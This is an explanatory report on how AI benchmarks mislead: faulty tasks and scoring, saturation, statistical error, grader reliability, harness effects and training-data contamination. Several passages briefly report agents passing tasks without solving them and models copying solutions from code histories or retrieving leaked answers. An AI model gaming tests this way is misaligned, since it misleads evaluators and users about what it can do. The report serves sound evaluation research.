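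Benchmarks for agents, which work through a task with software tools, have more places where faults can go unnoticed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025; a different Zhu) set two conditions for these benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

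A clear example of flawed scoring is the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it makes no change. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, the scoring program tried too narrow a range of inputs and overstated success by 31 percentage points. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, without solving anything, though this does not mean that the agents on the leaderboard exploited the flaw.

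Careful human review does not remove every fault from a benchmark, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited.

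That figure is easy to misread because OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. The problems that o3 usually solved may include others, especially ones whose tests are too easy to pass, since an audit of failures would miss those.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, the description of one problem covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. If all 82 problems are impossible, no model can legitimately score above 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so progress may have appeared to slow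 partly because scores were near that limit. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers counted 249. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

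The score of 80.3% is too high to have come from sound tasks alone. It represents about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken tasks. At least 56 passes must therefore have been on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the description.

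### When the best models all score the same

Even a sound benchmark stops being informative once the leading models have nearly identical scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that the benchmark allows. They measured this for 60 text benchmarks with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

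R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The best and fifth-best scores are s₁ and s₅, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE. It was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that nearly half are saturated.

That conclusion depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark with 500 items counts as if it had 22. If the best model scores 80% on that benchmark and the fifth-best scores 76%, the index is 0.90, which they class as very high saturation. With all 500 items in the formula, it would be 0.10, which they class as low. When they tried the full item counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of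 five, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark that models have mastered from one where they are all stuck at 30%. If the benchmark is valid and the scores are near 100%, saturation is good news, because the models can do the task.

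Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more items lowers the SE used in the formula.

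Developers can keep using a benchmark long after it stops revealing differences between models. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that the benchmark was still widely used after 2024.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

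Faulty problems that no model can solve lower every model's score without changing the ranking. If one model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and another solves 380, removing the 82 faulty ones raises their scores from 80% and 76% to 96% and 91%, and the first model is still ahead.

This defence holds only if the faults affect all models equally, and in SWE-bench Verified they did not. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's problems without solving them correctly, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and at least one of its solutions drew on knowledge of later versions of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

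Averages over many benchmarks are more reliable. Zhu reports that removing every benchmark with suspected contamination from one combined index barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998). But even a mediocre set of tests will usually rank this year's models above last year's. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, which is a much harder test of a benchmark.

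Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks. Desai and colleagues' rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 with those of Stanford's HELM across ten shared benchmarks, but only three models appeared in both datasets. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. On four other benchmarks, where the two teams' prompts led to differently formatted answers, the average correlation was 0.25.

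Zhu found that a model's average score on non-economic benchmarks explains 77% of the variance in its scores on economic ones, which include GDPval, a set of professional tasks. This is the best evidence that benchmarks predict useful work. But GDPval is itself a benchmark, and the same company ran all twelve tests with the same harness, so some of the agreement may come from shared methods.

There is little evidence from actual work. METR's pilot is consistent with the benchmarks, since people worked faster with the newer model, but in Epoch AI's office trial a high rank did not mean a model was good enough for the job. Neither trial can help a company choose between two models released in the same month with scores two points apart.

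## How precise are benchmark scores, and how reliable are the graders?

Whether a two-point lead means anything depends partly on how many items the benchmark has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set of questions that the benchmark's developers could have written. A different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the larger set. For accuracy p on n independent items,

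SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that solves 80% of 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

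This margin matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark's questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on those questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the whole aim is to know those questions. Most benchmarks, however, are supposed to measure a broader ability.

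### Comparing two models

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 items and model B solves 385, a lead of 3.0 points. If the models had taken different tests, the standard error of the lead would be about 2.6 points. But they took the same test, and the items that both solved or both failed do not favour either model. If A alone solved 40 items and B alone solved 25, the standard error of the lead is

SE = √([(40 + 25)/500 − 0.03²]/500) ≈ 0.016

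or 1.6 points. The lead is then 1.87 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed to pass the usual 5% threshold, which means that equally good models would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. Had just one of B's 25 items gone to A instead, the lead would have been 3.4 points and would have passed. An evaluator does better to report a lead of 3.0 points, give or take 3.1, than to announce only whether it is significant.

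This paired comparison requires each model's result on each item. Evaluators routinely discard these results after computing the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. Wang found that across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired lead was usually close to that of a single model's score, so readers who have only the averages can use the single-score error to estimate the lead's. In the example above, the standard error is 1.6 points for the lead and 1.8 for a single score.

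Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how standard errors can change a decision. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins on the third by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because that benchmark has far more independent questions than the other two.

### Clusters, repeated runs and many comparisons

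The simple formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this clustering, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

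Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a lead must be about 11 points to be significant with one answer per problem and no pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

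Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, makes repeated answers more consistent but can increase the part of the variance that repeats cannot remove. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one that it always gets right, and a 40% question can become one that it always gets wrong. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples that part of the variance.

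An evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a true three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. With 198 questions, as in the widely used science test GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

Leaderboards add another problem, because they compare many pairs of models and some pairs will differ by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ significantly in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and it reduced the rate to 4%. Among six real models tested on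 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after. One of those three fell just short of significance under another defensible method. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other in a public comparison were not significant after correction.

Current practice is uneven. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming benchmark with 1,006 problems, gives a confidence interval for every score and uses paired tests, but the intervals leave out variation between runs and the tests are uncorrected. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends repeating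 trials, calculating in advance how many items are needed, and reporting uncertainty. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning prompts on 70–80% of the items and reporting the score on the other 20–30%. This prevents the evaluator from fitting the harness to the test, but makes the score less precise. A 500-item benchmark would leave only 100 to 150 items for the final score, and the margin of error on a score of 80% would be 6 to 8 percentage points.

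### How much does the harness matter?

A margin of error usually applies only to the harness the evaluator used. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a family of language models, reran competitors' models and compared the results with the scores those competitors had published. The median difference over 18 comparisons was about two points, but two coding scores differed by roughly 13. One was Dream-7B's score on HumanEval, which its developers reported as 57.9% and *dQwen3.5* reported as 44.5%. The two teams had chosen different ways to generate the model's answers or to process them afterwards.

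Agents are often more sensitive because the harness also supplies their tools and manages their memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The six leading models on the standard harness were within 4.9 points of each other, so changing the harness affected the score more than switching between those models. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another. Removing tools can also help. One company raised its agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

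The wording and formatting of a prompt can change a benchmark score a lot or hardly at all. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four prompt wordings on MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Earlier research that Messing cites found a spread of 76 points from formatting alone. Larger token budgets, which let a model reason for longer, generally raise both the score and the cost.

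A benchmark score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a test of biological data analysis, Opus 4.8 tried 21 tasks three times each using Claude Code. It passed eight tasks (38%) at least once but only two (10%) all three times. The higher figure is more relevant to users who can recognise a good result and discard the others, and the lower one to users who need every run to work.

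Zhang and colleagues argue that when agents do long tasks and the models are about equally capable, the harness often matters more than the model. Their examples are mostly striking cases from leaderboards, and *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, found much smaller effects. The average effect of each harness was under one point, while the nine models' averages spanned 27 points. But the models in that test differed widely in capability, and the score of one, Claude Haiku 4.5, still varied by 5.3 points across harnesses. An evaluator comparing two close competitors should therefore test both on at least two harnesses before ranking them.

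A single harness doesn't suit every purpose. A company that will use Claude Code needs to know how well a model works there, while a government worried about misuse needs to know what a model can do with the best tools available. The International Network's guidance recommends always marking answers the same way, but varying prompts and settings to the extent that the test's purpose allows. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) recommends publishing a range of scores across settings instead of a single figure, although its evidence comes only from four-option multiple-choice tests.

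### Measuring agreement between graders

After the model has answered, someone or something has to mark the answer. The simplest check on graders is how often two of them agree, but this can be misleading because graders who mostly give the same verdict will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 75% of answers and agree on 80% of them. If each passed 75% of answers at random, both would pass 56.25% and both would fail 6.25%, so they would agree 62.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. The graders achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

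Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer gets the same mark. Graders in the first round of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time. If each had passed 5% of the projects, chance would have produced 90.5% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.41.

Cohen's kappa is designed for two fixed graders and unordered categories. For larger panels, missing marks or a scale from 1 to 5, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where scores decide whether a developer may release a model. These cut-offs are conventions. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

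### Programs, people and models as graders

Grading programs always give the same answer the same mark, but the mark may be wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France, and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Before marking, a program may have to find the final answer in a longer response. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared programs that do this for cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, the scores for identical responses differed by up to 79.7 points depending on the program used. The problems and answer keys can be faulty too. Epoch AI lists an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

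Human experts can judge work that no program can mark, but they cost much more. They may still disagree if nobody has defined what a good answer is. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement (alpha) was −0.203, worse than chance. Crowd workers, who are paid or volunteer members of the public, are cheaper and suit questions about what ordinary users prefer. But they can't reliably check a proof or a diagnosis, and a few votes can change a close ranking. Research cited by Messing found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between pairs of answers, was enough to change which model came first.

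Language models are now common graders because they are fast and can mark free text. Caban reports a study that compared several automatic graders with two human annotators. Agreement with each human, measured by kappa, was 0.049 for simple text matching, 0.432 for a panel of three language models, and 0.567 for a single small model, GPT-4o-mini. Kappa between the two humans was 0.835. Newer models may do better, but the comparison suggests that adding graders does not help if the new ones are worse or make the same mistakes.

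In Caban's own survey, three newer models read all 55 papers and answered the same questions as Caban. Their alphas with Caban ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 on which measure of agreement a paper reported, and from 0.41 to 0.73 on whether that measure suited the study. Caban is only one expert, and has a thesis to defend, so not every disagreement was the models' mistake. But 8–10% of the quotations that the models offered as evidence did not appear in the papers.

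Some of a model grader's inconsistency is random, and averaging repeated marks can reduce it. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which one model marked the same 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. Its marks varied much more at high temperatures, but its average marks ranked the answers equally well.

Averaging repeated marks from the same grader cannot remove its bias. Model graders tend to favour longer answers, and when comparing two answers they may favour one because of its position. Evaluators can reduce the position effect by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Models may also prefer their own answers or those of related models. Caban recommends using graders from at least two developers, because this bias can be large enough to distort rankings.

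The choice of grader can affect a score more than any other part of the evaluation. Messing had three models grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Differences between the graders, including how their grades varied by response and prompt, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the grading prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) likewise found that changing the scoring method moved estimates of unsafe behaviour more than changing the set of test prompts did.

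Adding test items does not reduce the error caused by differences in graders' strictness. Suppose that error is 3 points and sampling error is 1.8 points. The combined standard error is √(1.8² + 3²), or 3.5 points. With ten times as many items, sampling error falls to 0.6 points, but the combined error is still 3.1 points. An evaluator who ignores grader error would report a very narrow margin around a score that another grader would not reproduce. In Messing's safety and political examples, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53–70% too small. Using three graders and three prompts for the safety benchmark would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

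### Do errors multiply in agent evaluations?

Tests of agents have more stages at which errors can enter. A model may generate the tasks, another may play a customer, and a third may mark the result. Caban argues that the losses multiply:

V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(grading)

Each V runs from 0 to 1 and represents the share of validity that stage preserves. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). There is good evidence that the middle stage can fail. In a study Caban cites, agents' success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also predicted agents' results with real users less accurately when those users spoke African American English than when they spoke standard American English.

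The formula is less convincing than the warning behind it. Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. It also combines three different kinds of quantity, so it is hard to say what 42% is a percentage of. Errors in a score can partly cancel, as when broken tasks lower it and a lenient grader raises it. Caban's estimates for τ-bench combine a fault rate from the airline tasks with a simulation error from the retail tasks. He could not calculate a total for any benchmark he examined. Most used a single program as the grader, for which agreement is undefined, and nobody had published the necessary comparison with people for the remaining one.

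Agreement between graders does not correct errors from earlier stages. If a simulated customer behaves unlike any real one, two graders may agree perfectly about a conversation that would never have happened. Each stage needs its own check against real users or expert judgement.

### How to qualify a grader

An AI evaluator can borrow the methods examination boards have long used to manage disagreement between examiners. Training starts with a written marking guide and examples close to the pass mark, where graders most need help. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that scoring methods with strict thresholds and explicit criteria were more stable across sets of prompts than those that relied on the grader's own sense of what is unsafe. For a model grader, the equivalent of training is tuning its instructions on answers that will not appear in its qualifying test.

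In that test, the grader marks answers for which experts have already settled on a verdict. The evaluator should count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately, because one kind can distort the score much more than the other. The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. If the grader passed every project that people passed, it would have to wrongly pass only 12% of the rest to produce that difference, so a grader can correctly fail 88% of bad work and still nearly triple a low score.

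The test also has to be large and hard enough. A grader who marks 45 of 50 answers correctly has an estimated accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Random samples may contain few difficult cases. For example, about 94% of the AILuminate responses were clearly safe, and most disagreement was about the other 6%. An evaluator should therefore add borderline answers and report the results on them separately.

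Once live marking starts, the evaluator can mix in more answers with known marks. These seeded answers must look like the rest, or human graders may take more care over them. Double marking catches problems that seeded answers miss. When researchers rechecked WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, for faulty tasks, a second person labelled every task without seeing the first person's labels, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83. The same procedure works for agents' results. A senior grader should settle each disagreement, since averaging the two marks would hide it. If marking everything twice costs too much, the evaluator can double-mark a random sample and all the borderline cases.

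A grader's qualification also has to expire, because people become stricter or more lenient over time and a provider may update a model grader without changing its name. A grader tuned on older models' work may also misjudge that of newer ones, as the Remote Labor Index's AI grader did. Graders therefore need to pass a new qualifying test for each generation of models, with some old answers to detect drift and some new ones to expose new kinds of mistake. If a grader fails, the evaluator should recheck everything that grader has marked since it last passed.

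## How does contamination distort scores, and how is it detected?

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes a score misleading even if the grading is perfect. It often happens by accident, because developers train models on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are posted. Publishing only the best results also inflates scores, but that is a deliberate choice.

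Suppose a model's true accuracy on a benchmark is 60%, a fifth of the items have leaked, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. Its reported score is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

The score inflation equals the leaked share times the gap between accuracy on leaked items and true accuracy, or 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. The same leak would add only one point to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 90%. Contamination therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones. It can also reverse a ranking, since a clean model that scores 65% would rank below the weaker contaminated model.

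An evaluator who knows which items leaked can score the model on the rest, but the leaked items may not be typical. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, were more likely to have close copies in training data. Removing the leaked problems would leave a harder test and make the model look worse than it is.

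### How items reach a model

The simplest route to contamination is a web crawl that collects a benchmark from a site where researchers share data. Solutions can leak the same way, since the public histories of SWE-bench's code projects contain the original fixes. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

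Training data can also contain test items in reworded or translated form. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that would teach a model to solve a test item without repeating its text. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. Such examples can appear without anyone copying the test, because exercises like flattening a nested list are common in programming courses. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that text matching does not easily catch translated items. Developers also use AI to reword training text on a large scale, which can multiply copies of any test item in it.

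Testing can itself expose a benchmark's items, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a commercial model's servers, where the company could log and train on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (a different Zhang from the harness paper's), thought that companies typically don't do this, but still held back a few items in case the rest leaked.

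A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the pages that one agent visited while answering medical questions. The agent retrieved a page containing both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark.

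Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence is weak. The estimate seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions where its searches found no links to benchmark material. A gap that small could easily be chance, and the agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions.

### Copies, answers and familiarity

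An exact copy gives the model a question's wording and often its answer. A leaked answer can help even if the model has never seen the question. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated this effect with 2,048 four-option programming tasks. The right option in each task depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh taught one copy of a model the facts for half the tasks and another copy the facts for the other half, then tested both on every task.

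The copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing, on tasks whose facts they had not learned. They scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose facts they had learned, depending on the model and the programming language, and rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain. If a fifth of a benchmark leaked, a gain of 10.7 points on those items would raise the total score by only 2.1 points. The effect in a commercial model could be larger or smaller, depending on how strongly training imprints the facts.

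Familiarity means that the model has practised on similar questions without seeing the ones in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the practised and unpractised halves, so it had not simply memorised answers. It did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because its accuracy on those puzzles was close to chance before and after training.

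Cronbach and Meehl repeated the rule that a test is a poor one if practice raises scores without improving the skill being tested. When Spiesberger and colleagues gave a model practice on MBPP, its score on another programming test, HumanEval, rose from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a gain in skill.

### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by checking for n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. They split each test item into all its runs of, say, 13 words, search the training data for them, and remove any document with a match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a stricter rule, which treats an item as suspicious if matching eight-word runs cover more than 80% of it.

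This method assumes a leaked item keeps its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the reworded copies they had found in Olmo 3's data. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces copies, and all the filters together removed 0.6% of the MBPP copies. The method also produces false alarms, since a reading test built on Wikipedia passages will match Wikipedia even if its questions never leaked.

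Embedding search can find reworded test items. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for the training examples closest to each test item. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small language models for robots and other devices, combines this with an n-gram search. But texts can be similar without being copies, so Spiesberger and colleagues used an AI judge to identify the copies. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 30% of one type of copy. They had the resources to search only 1% of the data from Olmo 3's first and largest stage of training.

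A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in every file. Model developers can then delete any document that contains it from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete the code from its first few characters. A model that can must have trained on a page with the code, though that page may only have discussed the benchmark. A model that can't may still have trained on the questions, because people who copy them to a forum will probably leave the code out.

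### Testing the model for traces

Outsiders rarely see the training data of commercial models, so they look for signs of contamination in the models' behaviour. Getting a model to recite test items, as OpenAI did, can prove it was trained on them, but a model that can't recite an item may still have learned from it.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items. A model that has never seen a benchmark's file has no reason to expect question 18 to follow question 17, but a model trained on the file may have learned the sequence. The test has four steps:

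1. Divide the items, in their published order, into about 50 groups.
2. For each group, calculate the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text in that order.
3. Shuffle the items within the group about 50 times, and average the same quantity over the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the original, and check whether the difference, averaged over all groups, is significantly above zero.

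An evaluator using this test can set the rate of false alarms in advance, which is rare among these methods. To measure how often the test misses contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on data in which they had planted ten test sets. The test detected all seven that appeared ten or more times and missed the three that appeared once. In further trials, about four copies were enough for detection. When they tested five public models on eight benchmarks, they found little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence, for Mistral-7B on a science benchmark, was borderline after they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

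The method assumes that the published order is arbitrary, so it can give false alarms if the items are numbered or grouped by topic. It misses paraphrases and copies in a different order. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

Membership tests check whether a model finds the suspect items more predictable than similar items it has certainly not seen. One item gives too weak a signal to be useful, so these tests combine hundreds or thousands of items. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three such methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the right answer was known. Only 201 of the 335 results, or 60%, were correct.

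The main difficulty is finding comparison items that differ from the suspect ones only in being unseen. One method wrongly flagged part of MMLU as training data for OLMo 2, probably because that part differs in style or difficulty from the part used for comparison. Another method uses an AI to write the comparison items. When the AI had only 2,000 texts to imitate, its writing was too easy to distinguish from the originals, and 12 of 32 results were correct, compared with 23 when it had far more text. Later stages of training can also erase the traces that membership tests look for, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that disclosure of training data is still the most reliable basis for calling a model uncontaminated.

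### Comparing old items with new ones

An evaluator who knows when a model's training data ends can compare the model's scores on items published before and after that date. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that the model had seen the older ones, provided that both sets are equally hard. If the items come from a competition that gets harder every year, scores would drop even without contamination.

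Models can also do better on older items because they already know the relevant facts, even if they have never seen the questions. For example, a model may know an obscure film's director from an encyclopedia. This isn't contamination, but it undermines benchmarks such as BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions with search turned off and four attempts per question. On 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. The new questions were probably not much harder, since people needed similar effort on both sets.

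A parallel test avoids much of this uncertainty. Researchers write new items that match the old ones as closely as possible, then compare scores on the two sets. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built in 2024 to check GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from AI. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. After further checks, the team kept 1,205 problems, chosen so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

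Zhang and colleagues took unusual care to show that their new problems matched GSM8k's. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on new problems written to match GSM8k than on GSM8k itself, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. The models that dropped most also tended to assign higher probabilities to GSM8k's text, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Yet Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Small drops are weak evidence of contamination, because sampling error alone could produce a gap of 3 points for a model that scores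 about 80%.

The leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models. This explanation also fits the fact that leaked answers add little to a score that is already high.

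Later studies found clearer evidence that leading models had been exposed to test material. All three models that OpenAI tested in 2026 could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled medical questions.

It is less clear how much this inflates the leading models' scores. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on three much smaller models. For every 10,000 training examples, they included about four reworded copies of each test item, roughly the rate they had found in Olmo 3's data. Accuracy on MuSR items the models had not practised was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. But copies of this one benchmark made up 5% of the examples, which may be more than a real training set contains. Zhu found that removing suspect benchmarks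 barely changed a combined ranking, which suggests that contamination affects individual scores more than the overall order of models.

### Defences and their costs

Keeping test items private protects them from web crawls but prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones. OpenAI's engineers could audit SWE-bench Verified only because they could read its problems and tests. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer has had access to a supposedly private test. Secrecy can be temporary. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it.

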